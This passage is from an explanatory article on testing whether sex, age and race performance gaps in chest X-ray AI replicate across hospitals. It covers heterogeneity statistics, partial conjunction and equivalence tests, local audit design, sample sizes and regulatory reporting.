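MIMIC-CXR, VinDr-CXR and the physician-labelled part of PadChest would make a good set for testing a claim about sex, because each got its labels in a different way. CheXpert would add patients but not a new labeller. To test a claim about race, the team would need data from a hospital outside the public collections.

The label has to mean the same thing at every hospital. The team could define "sick" as having an effusion, a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, which all three datasets label. The definition of "healthy" would still affect the results through the training and the threshold, so the team should also match that as far as the labels allow.

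Patient groups and views also need to match. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, which compared American veterans with the patients in MIMIC-CXR, used the same six age bands and four views for both and calculated each patient's age at the time of the X-ray. If hospitals have different mixes of age and view, the team can calculate the gap within each combination and average the results with the same weights everywhere:

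$$g_i = \sum_s a_s\,(\text{FPR}_{i,s,\text{women}} - \text{FPR}_{i,s,\text{men}})$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap at hospital $i$, $s$ is a combination of view and age band, and $a_s$ is its weight. The team should also report the unmatched gap, because that gap describes how many more women than men the program misses at that hospital.

Matching reduces precision. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, the average AUROC gap for a typical model had to reach 0.066 to be statistically significant, before any correction for multiple tests. When they also matched on view and age band, the threshold rose to 0.143 because the groups became so small. A team should therefore match only on a few variables that it has good reason to suspect.

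### A replication that changed only the labels

Researchers can also test a finding by changing the labels while keeping the hospital the same. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five vision-language models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH images, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age band, finding and label. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu detected 67%.

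Errors in the NIH labels could have been why HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected no pneumothorax in that dataset, and many of its positive images show a lung that doctors had already treated, with a drain still in the chest. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The two models again detected none of the 432 cases, not even the 144 largest, while MedGemma detected 47% and Lingshu 86%. Faulty labels therefore cannot explain why two of the models found nothing, although the change of dataset did affect the other two models' detection rates.

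SIIM-ACR reuses NIH images, although Kale and Bajwa call it an independent dataset. Some images may have been in both samples. The finding held when the labels changed, but nobody has tested it at a second hospital.

Kale and Bajwa also could not use the second dataset to test the study's finding of no significant gap by sex or age, because their copy of SIIM-ACR did not include either attribute. The original image files have fields for both, as *Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Pneumothorax Detection Using Chest X-ray Images* describes, so another team could still run the check. For the two failing models, though, the absence of a pneumothorax gap means little, because a model that misses every case misses the same share of women and men.

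### Fix the threshold rule and estimate each gap

In a replication, every new model needs its own threshold, so the team fixes a rule for setting it, such as 80% sensitivity on held-back images. In a transfer, the team can either keep the original threshold or reset it. Keeping it shows what would happen if a hospital installed the program unchanged, while resetting it shows what would happen if the hospital first adjusted the program to its own patients. The team should choose one in advance as its main result and also report the other and the AUROC gap.

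The team then estimates the signed gap at each hospital and resamples patients to find its standard error. Because it trains new models, it also has to allow for chance in the training. Suppose that resampling patients at North gives a standard error of 0.012, and that the gap varies between five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error of the average gap is then

$$\sqrt{0.012^2 + \frac{0.02^2}{5}} = 0.015$$

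With an FPR of around 20%, the patient part alone takes about 2,200 sick women and as many sick men. The results for the three hospitals are:

| Hospital | FPR gap, women minus men | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| East | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| West | −0.01 | 0.015 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

The gaps at North and West differ by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.021 (p = 0.001). The gaps at North and East differ by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.025 (p = 0.69). Pairwise comparisons are easy to follow with three hospitals, but ten hospitals would have 45 pairs, so researchers usually test all the hospitals at once.

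### Measure how much the hospitals differ

Heterogeneity is variation in the true gap between hospitals, beyond what sampling explains. The usual test for it, Cochran's Q, measures how far each hospital's gap is from a weighted average, relative to its standard error. With $g_i$ for the gap at hospital $i$ and $s_i$ for its standard error,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad \bar g = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad Q = \sum_i w_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

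The weights give more influence to hospitals with more precise results. Here the weighted average is 0.030, and

$$Q = 3.87 + 0.95 + 7.29 = 12.1$$

with the terms in the order North, East and West. If all $k$ hospitals had the same true gap, Q would be about $k - 1$ on average, which is 2 here. A value of 12.1 or more would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 studies (p = 0.002), so the three hospitals probably do not share one gap.

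A non-significant Q would have been much weaker evidence. Higgins and López-López (2025) warn in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that the test has low power in most applications. If the true gaps varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of two points, three studies as precise as these would give a significant Q only about 30% of the time.

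Researchers often report I-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation between the measured gaps that comes from real differences and not from sampling:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0, \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}\right) = \frac{12.1 - 2}{12.1} = 83\%$$

I-squared compares the real differences between the gaps with the sampling error, so it rises as studies get larger, and 83% doesn't necessarily mean that the gaps differ a lot. If the standard errors were half as large and the measured gaps the same, it would be 96%. Higgins and López-López cite a review of 134 meta-analyses of how common various conditions are, where the median I-squared was 96.9%, because such studies can be so large that even trivial differences stand out from the sampling error. Comparisons of chest X-ray datasets with tens of thousands of images could have the same problem. The usual labels of low, moderate and high for 25%,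 50% and 75% were meant only as a rough guide for randomised trials.

The between-hospital standard deviation, written τ (tau), does measure the size of the differences, in the same units as the gap. A common estimate is

$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0, \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}\right)$$

which gives τ = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. Halving the standard errors would barely change it, to 0.040. This is the number to report when the question is how much a gap varies between hospitals, and Higgins and López-López recommend it for that purpose.

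With three hospitals, however, the estimate of τ is very uncertain. The Q-profile method gives a 95% interval from about 0.012 to 0.24 in this example, so the standard deviation of the true gaps across hospitals could be little more than one percentage point or more than 20.

### Predict the gap at a fourth hospital

A random-effects analysis treats each hospital's true gap as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal one, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It weights each hospital by $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$, which makes the weights more equal than before. In the example, the estimated mean is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.08.

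That interval describes the average gap, which may be far from the gap at any one hospital. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates this with two sets of medical trials. One has eight real trials that agree closely, and the other has 80 invented trials whose results vary widely. Both give the same mean and standard error. Someone who saw only those two numbers would not know that the treatment helps in some of the invented trials and harms in others.

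To show what a new study might find, they proposed a prediction interval. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the formula as

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from a t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ. For three hospitals and a 95% interval, it is 12.7, so the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.59. The FPR at a fourth hospital could therefore be anywhere from 52 points higher for men to 59 points higher for women, a range too wide to be informative.

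Some software replaces the multiplier with 1.96, which would give an interval from −0.05 to 0.12. This interval looks much more informative only because the calculation treats τ as known. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the original formula falls short of its intended coverage when there are few studies. A simulation-based method reaches it on average even with three studies, but a particular interval can still cover far less than 95% of the true gaps, or almost all of them.

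More hospitals would make the interval more trustworthy but not necessarily narrow. Ten hospitals with the same mean, spread and precision would give −0.06 to 0.12. That would still be useful, because it would show that the next hospital could have a large gap against women, no gap, or a gap against men. The interval would apply only to hospitals similar to those in the study, so one based on ten American teaching hospitals would not predict the gap at a clinic in Hanoi.

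### Count the hospitals that have the gap

A finding can replicate even if its size varies widely between hospitals. Gaps of 3, 6 and 12 points are very different in size, but all three disadvantage women. Conversely, one hospital with a very large gap can make the average gap significant even if no other hospital has one. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) describes a published analysis of 17 heart trials whose overall result was significant only when one particular trial was included.

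A partial conjunction test checks whether a gap is real in at least $u$ of $n$ hospitals. Its null hypothesis is that at least $n - u + 1$ of the effects are null (*A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, 2025). When testing for a gap against women in at least two of three hospitals, the null is that two or more have no such gap. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same test to find on how many datasets one language program is really better than another.

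The team starts with a one-sided p-value for each hospital, because it stated the direction in advance:

| Hospital | Gap divided by standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.0 | 0.00003 |
| East | 2.5 | 0.0062 |
| West | −0.67 | 0.75 |

*Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes a method by Benjamini and Heller that ignores the $u - 1$ smallest p-values and combines the rest. For $u = 2$, the team ignores North, because if only one hospital had a real gap, it could be the one with the smallest p-value. Evidence for a second hospital has to come from the other two. A simple way to combine their p-values is to multiply the smaller one by the number of hospitals left, which gives 2 × 0.0062 = 0.012. The results therefore support a gap against women in at least two of the three hospitals. For all three, the p-value is the largest in the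 table, 0.75, so the results don't support the claim that every hospital has the gap.

Other ways of combining p-values give somewhat different results. Fisher's method, which uses the product of all the p-values, gives 0.030. The method Jaljuli and colleagues prefer, which multiplies only p-values of at most 0.05, gives 0.014. The conclusion is the same here, but in a closer case a team could pick whichever method gave a significant result, so it should name one in advance. A team that had not stated a direction would also have to double the p-value, to 0.025.

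The team can test its two-point minimum the same way after subtracting 0.02 from each gap. The evidence for a gap above two points is then significant for at least one hospital (p = 0.01), but not for two or more (p = 0.13). So at least two hospitals have some gap against women, but the tests clearly show a gap large enough to matter at only one.

If North's result prompted the study, it should not count as a confirmation of itself. Leaving North out and testing whether at least one of the other two has the gap again gives a p-value of 0.012. The p-value always stays the same when the original result is left out, provided that result had the smallest p-value, and this makes the test well suited to replication.

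Jaljuli and colleagues also run the test in both directions, which can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in an average. In 28 trials comparing chemotherapy regimens, the average showed no significant difference in the risk of a low white blood cell count, but the risk was higher in at least ten trials and lower in at least three. In the invented study, the same check gives no evidence that any hospital has a gap against men, since West's gap of −0.01 is well within the range of chance.

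A partial conjunction test cannot detect a flaw that the hospitals share. If the same labeller created the gaps at North and East, the p-value would still be 0.012, so the choice of datasets matters as much as the statistics. A large p-value does not show that a finding fails to replicate, because the studies may have been too small.

### Test a claim of no gap

West's gap is not significant, but the team cannot conclude from this that West has no gap. For that it needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every gap large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the gap is below the upper limit, here +0.02, and the other whether it is above the lower limit, −0.02:

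$$z_U = \frac{g - 0.02}{s}, \qquad z_L = \frac{g + 0.02}{s}$$

Both tests have to be significant to show equivalence. At West, $z_U$ is −2.0 (p = 0.02), so the team can rule out a gap of two points or more against women. But $z_L$ is only 0.67 (p = 0.25), so a gap of two points or more against men remains possible. The 90% confidence interval also fails to show equivalence, because it runs from −0.035 to 0.015 and would have to lie entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. The team can say that West lacks the gap they were looking for, but not that the program treats women and men alike there.

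Showing equivalence takes many patients. If the true gap were zero and the FPR around 20%, a hospital would need about 6,900 sick women and as many sick men to have an 80% chance of showing that a model's gap is within two points. Kale and Bajwa's study could detect a gap of 5.1 points 80% of the time. If that figure is for an ordinary 5% test, the standard error was about 1.8 points. The 90% interval would then extend three points in either direction, so even an observed gap of zero would not have established equivalence within two points.

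The same reasoning applies to a claim that two hospitals have the same gap. The gaps at North and East differ by only one point, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 5 points, which is too wide to show that they are the same. A significant gap can also be too small to matter, as Tomek and colleagues point out. With enough patients, a half-point gap would be clearly different from zero but still within the two-point limit.

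### Interpret the outcome

In the invented study, women fare worse at two hospitals, but West has no gap of two points or more against them. This rules out the claim that the procedure produces such a gap everywhere but does not explain why West is different. To find out, the team can run each hospital's models on the other hospitals' images, as Glocker and colleagues did. If every model shows the gap on North's images and none shows it on West's, the cause is in the patients, images or labels rather than in where the model was trained. Radiologists can then relabel a random sample from both hospitals without seeing the original labels or the patients' sex. If instead North's models show the gap on every hospital's images, the cause is more likely in North's training data.

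| Outcome | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Same direction at every hospital, different flaws in the data, small τ with a narrow interval | Good evidence that the gap is systematic; similar hospitals should expect it |
| Same direction at every hospital, large τ | The direction replicates but the size does not; each hospital has to measure its own |
| Gap in at least two hospitals, but ruled out at another | The gap is not universal; the next step is to compare patients, labels and models |
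| Clear gaps in opposite directions | The finding does not replicate, and the average gap is misleading |
| Same gap at hospitals that share a labeller | The gap may be real or a labelling fault; only new labels can decide |
| Gap disappears when radiologists relabel the same images | Label error produced most or all of the measured gap |
| Gap disappears after matching on age and view | The mix of patients or images explains it, but the program may still miss more patients in one group |
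| FPR gap changes with the threshold, with no AUROC gap that matters | The threshold is the likely cause, and the gap may change again at the next hospital |
| Equivalence established at every hospital | No gap that matters at these hospitals, for this model or procedure and this threshold rule |
| No significant gap, but wide intervals | The question is still open, and the team needs more patients |

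## What replication changes in a clinical audit

A hospital that uses or plans to buy a program for reading chest X-rays can audit it by comparing its results with reliable diagnoses for the hospital's own patients. The hospital can usually consult earlier findings too. The developer may report that the program works equally well for women and men, or a study from another hospital may report that it doesn't. How far the hospital should trust such reports depends on how much the gap between women and men varies between hospitals.

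Suppose a small audit covers 80 women and 80 men with a finding, and the program's sensitivity is one point higher for women, with a standard error of six points. At similar hospitals, sensitivity was five points lower for women on average. If the local gap is $g$ with standard error $s$, and the gaps elsewhere have average $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate for this hospital is

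$$\hat g = \frac{\bar g/\tau^2 + g/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}$$

If τ is two points, the estimate is a 4.4-point disadvantage for women, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.1. The hospital should then assume that women are worse off, whatever its own small audit found. If τ is eight points, the estimate is 1.2 points and the interval runs from −8 to 11, so the hospital needs more data. Both intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the average and spread at other hospitals as known.

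### Choosing a response

A hospital that finds a gap between subgroups can change the threshold, ask for a retrained model, correct the labels in its audit, or refuse the product.

Changing the threshold makes sense when the program ranks patients equally well in both groups, but the new threshold has to come from local data. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial programs on 774 people from a South African survey, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. In an earlier evaluation, one of the programs, CAD4TB, reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 on its 100-point scale. In South Africa, the same version detected only 64% of cases at that threshold, and the threshold had to be lowered to 3 to reach 90%.

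If the program ranks one group's images less accurately, changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes a test of adult chest X-ray software on children. The software caught half of the pneumothoraces in children aged two and under, and lowering the threshold from 15% to 11% raised that only to 60%. Such a gap calls for retraining, which the buyer of a commercial product usually has to leave to the developer. Evidence from several hospitals helps persuade the developer, who can dismiss one hospital's result as a local problem.

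If the gap disappears when radiologists relabel the images, the hospital should correct the labels in its audit and leave the program as it is.

It is reasonable for a hospital to refuse a program when a gap between patient groups is large enough to matter and neither the hospital nor the developer can close it. The hospital can also refuse to use the program for just one group, such as the youngest children. Before switching to a competitor, it should check whether other products have the same gap. In South Africa, 11 of the 12 programs ranked patients aged 55 and over less accurately than those aged 15 to 34, so switching suppliers would probably not have helped older patients much.

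Few institutions seem to plan for withdrawing AI tools. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI. Of the frameworks reviewed, 84% covered planning and 24% covered continuous improvement, but none discussed when to withdraw a tool.

### The cost of trusting the wrong result

A hospital can act on a gap it does not have, or trust a result showing no gap when it has one. In this made-up example, a program looks for pneumonia in 10,000 women, 1,000 of whom have it. The scores follow the same bell curves as before, so a threshold of 0.66 gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 25%. Where there is a gap, women score 0.3 lower than men, and lowering their threshold to 0.36 corrects it.

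| Situation at this hospital | Threshold for women | Cases missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, threshold unchanged | 0.66 | 200 | 2,290 |
| No gap, but the hospital corrects for one | 0.36 | 127 | 3,230 |
| Gap, but the hospital trusts a clean result | 0.66 | 295 | 1,520 |
| Gap, and the hospital corrects it | 0.36 | 200 | 2,290 |

Correcting for a gap that doesn't exist flags about 940 more healthy women and finds 73 more cases. Extra false positives can lead to harms such as more imaging, antibiotics and hospital admissions, according to AuntMinnieEurope. If an audit misses a real gap, trusting its result leaves about 95 more cases undetected. That mistake is also harder to notice, because doctors who follow up flagged images will see the false alarms, but the missed patients will have been sent home or to the back of the queue.

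Rejecting a program that reads X-rays may also harm patients, so the fair comparison is with the care they would get without it. In 2022, about 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis went undetected, and Qin and colleagues note that countries with many cases are short of radiologists. A clinic that rejects a program because it works less well for older people may leave their X-rays unread.

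### Published audits of products in use

Few commercial AI products have published results by patient group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of 252 radiology products, found on 29 November 2024 by searching PubMed and the Health AI Register, a database of products approved for sale in Europe. Only 24 of the 79 chest X-ray studies reported performance by sex, age or race. Across all kinds of imaging, eight studies gave both patient numbers and results by race. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report on patient groups. One author did the search, so it may have missed some studies.

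An overall figure is weak evidence of how well a product performs for a small group. In studies of Lunit Insight CXR, the most studied product, sensitivity averaged 84%. Walston and colleagues calculate that if women account for 47% of cases, their sensitivity could be as low as 66% if every missed case were a woman. For a group with 14% of the cases, it could be zero. Sixteen of the product's 34 studies report results for at least one group, so it is a good candidate for testing whether disparities replicate, but Walston and colleagues did not compare the disparities across studies.

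The tuberculosis programs have some of the best evidence. In South Africa, Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between women and men. Their sample included 118 women and 140 men with tuberculosis, so they could reliably detect only sensitivity gaps of about ten percentage points or more. *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19* tested two products in Malawi and Zambia and found no significant differences by age or gender, but its confidence intervals were wide.

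Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with the program qXR. People with scores of at least 0.1 were eligible for a sputum test for most of the study, and 382 tested positive. Their published counts give these sensitivities at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5:

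| Group | Positive sputum test | Score of 0.5 or more | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 289 | 250 | 87% |
| Women | 93 | 77 | 83% |
| Aged 15–39 | 193 | 170 | 88% |
| Aged 40 and over | 189 | 157 | 83% |

The sex gap is 3.7 points (95% interval −5 to 12) and the age gap is 5.0 points (−2 to 12). Both intervals include zero, so even a study of more than 50,000 people could not establish either gap. The sensitivities are also too high because they leave out people with tuberculosis who scored below 0.1.

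Performance was worse in older people in both Uganda and South Africa. The underdiagnosis results from MIMIC-CXR showed the opposite pattern, with models calling sick patients healthy most often when they were young. Qin and colleagues suggest that older people more often have scars from earlier tuberculosis or other lung disease, which make an image harder to read. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an age finding from one task applies to another, even if it has replicated well within the first.

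Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex, set so that a person at the threshold had a 2% chance of testing positive. The thresholds ranged from 0.47 for men under 40 to 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. At the same specificity, they raised overall sensitivity only to 76.9%, from 75.0% with a shared threshold of 0.65. They direct a limited number of sputum tests to the people most likely to need them, which is a different aim from equal sensitivity across groups. Women aged 40 and over must score 0.89 instead of 0.65 to be tested, so the program cannot find more cases among them and may find fewer.

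*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports results from live use of a non-commercial COVID-19 program at 12 Minnesota hospitals. In early 2021, the program scored 5,335 images, including those of 258 patients with the disease, with an AUROC of 0.70. The paper reports that the program worked better for men and for non-white patients, both in Minnesota and on 2,002 images from Emory University in Georgia. This would mean that the same gaps appeared in another hospital system, but the abstract describes performance as similar in men and women. The highest AUROC, 0.94 for Asian patients, has an interval from 0.86 to 1.0.

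### How many patients an audit needs

To compare sensitivity between two groups, a hospital needs enough patients who have the finding. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true sensitivities in the smaller and larger groups, $k$ the number of cases in the larger group for each case in the smaller one, and $\bar p$ the sensitivity over all cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the smaller group needs about

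$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{(1+1/k)\,\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)/k}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 85% in the other, two groups of equal size need about 900 cases each. If the larger group has four times as many cases, the smaller one needs about 550. Adding still more patients to the larger group helps little, since the smaller one would need about 430 cases even if the comparison group were unlimited.

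The table converts the 550 cases into numbers of patients, using the share of MIMIC-CXR images with each finding. It assumes the smaller group makes up a fifth of patients and that the hospital X-rays 10,000 different people a year.

| Finding | Share with the finding | Patients in the smaller group | All patients | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 20.0% | 2,750 | 13,800 | 1.4 |
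| Enlarged heart | 14.9% | 3,700 | 18,500 | 1.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.4% | 16,200 | 80,900 | 8.1 |

Published evaluations are usually much smaller. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* included 940 adults from two countries, of whom 197 had an effusion and 21 a pneumothorax. Even for effusion, a comparison of women and men could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 patient groups had fewer than 300 cancers each.

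In a supplement, Walston and colleagues recommend at least 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, based on a comparison of sensitivities of 85% and 95%. A hospital that used this figure could reliably detect a ten-point gap, but it would need about four times as many cases to detect a five-point gap. Even by their more lenient standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small.

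A hospital also has to look for disease among patients the program did not flag. If it confirms diagnoses only for flagged patients, it will never count the missed cases, and sensitivity will look close to perfect. Sung and colleagues had to assume what share of people with scores below 0.1 had tuberculosis. They estimated qXR's sensitivity at 79% if the share was 0.1%, and 66% if it was 0.3%. Because about 83% of the people screened were in this untested group, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the assumed share changed the estimate by 13 points. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients would reduce this uncertainty, though the sample has to be large when disease is rare.

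### Where nobody records race

Without data on race, a hospital's audit cannot measure a race gap, confirm one reported in the United States, or check whether a fix has worked. Programs that predict race from X-rays are accurate on American images, but they may not be a suitable way to fill in the missing data.

In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that predict sex, age and race from chest X-rays stay accurate abroad. They trained the sex and age classifiers on American datasets, and the race classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then ran them on seven datasets from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam. On most of these, the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for sex and 0.80 for age. The race classifiers had AUROCs above 0.82 on American data, but abroad their predictions differed substantially from the make-up of each country's population.

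The foreign datasets did not record race, so Bachina and colleagues compared the classifier's predictions with census figures. This is a good check for the Asian datasets, because more than 99% of people in those countries would count as Asian in the American census. It is weaker for Brazil and Spain, where a hospital's patients may not resemble the national population. Bachina and colleagues conclude that a classifier's ability to predict race from an X-ray may depend on the setting in which it was trained.

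Even a fairly accurate race classifier would hide part of a gap if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the diagnostic program. Suppose 80% of the patients it labels Black are Black, 90% of those it labels white are white, and the rest belong to the other group. The measured gap would then be 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 times the true one. A five-point gap would look like 3.5 points, and the hospital would need about twice as many patients to detect it. If the two programs' mistakes are related, perhaps because the same scanner settings affect both, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

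Walston and colleagues suggest that hospitals with missing data also test the product on a benchmark dataset that includes those data. Testing it on CheXpert could reveal a race gap at Stanford, which would be a reason for concern elsewhere. However, the test would not measure the gap in Alicante or Hanoi, and the developer may have trained the product on the same images.

Hospitals outside the United States may also have more important gaps to look for. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR's specificity in South Africa was 37% for people who had had tuberculosis before and 87% for those who had not. That 50-point difference is far larger than the race gaps in the American data, and an audit that copied the American list of patient groups would miss it. The South African survey also recorded race, but Qin and colleagues chose to leave it out of their protocol, so they could not compare results by ethnicity.

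### What regulators and guidelines ask for

According to Walston and colleagues, clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs adequately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. Companies do not have to publish the evidence they submit. Yang and colleagues noted that the FDA does not require tests on outside data.

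Little public information is available on how approved devices perform in different patient groups. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 691 FDA-cleared devices, 95.5% of which had no demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 approved products it examined in Japan. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had a registered trial, which might have provided this information.

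Products can also change after approval. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*, reports that the FDA's clearance of qXR-Detect includes a plan for later changes to the software. A hospital should therefore record which version it audited and repeat at least part of the audit after an update.

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk medical AI to meet standards for data, accuracy, risk management, documentation and monitoring after sale. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Act does not require an audit by sex at each hospital, so a hospital that wants one will have to arrange it itself.

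For tuberculosis, the World Health Organization (WHO) advises against using one threshold everywhere and recommends that each program choose its own through a local calibration study. Using the WHO's toolkit, Qin and colleagues calculated that such a study needs at least 138 confirmed cases. That is enough to estimate an overall sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, but far too few to compare patient groups.

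Walston and colleagues recommend that published studies follow reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI, and that researchers describe their patients' sex, age and race even when they expect no difference in performance. Guidelines for authors do not help with the many products that have no published studies.

### Local audits at small hospitals

The argument for testing every product locally is strong. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports that Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the 2024 transfer study, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models thoroughly on their own data. Zhang adds that hospitals with enough data should train their own models.

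A small hospital may not have enough radiologist time for these readings. If a radiologist spent two minutes on each of the 13,800 images in the effusion example, the work would take 460 hours, or more than 11 working weeks. Existing reports and later scans could replace many of the readings, but their errors could carry over into the audit. Software is less of an obstacle. Ruffle and colleagues offer a free dashboard that compares results between patient groups without any programming, although they built it for brain scans.

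It is more realistic for hospitals to share the work. Walston and colleagues propose networks of outside laboratories that would help hospitals check products. Hospitals could also combine their own audits if they use the same product version, threshold and definition of the finding. Twelve hospitals with 80 cases in each group would together have 960 per group, about as many as a single audit needs to detect a five-point gap. The standard error of the average gap would be 1.7 points if the true gap were the same at every hospital, and 2.1 points if it varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of four points. With that much variation, the average could still be a misleading estimate of the gap at any one hospital.

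A small hospital can focus its effort where results from elsewhere are least reliable. If a product has missed more disease in older patients at many similar hospitals, a radiologist can check the product's negative calls for older patients from the first day, without waiting years for local data to confirm the gap. The hospital can stop these checks if local results later rule out a gap that matters. For sex and race, the size and sometimes the direction of the gap vary more, so results from elsewhere are less useful. The hospital should at least check the threshold locally, read a random sample of negative calls, and pool the results with hospitals that serve similar patients.
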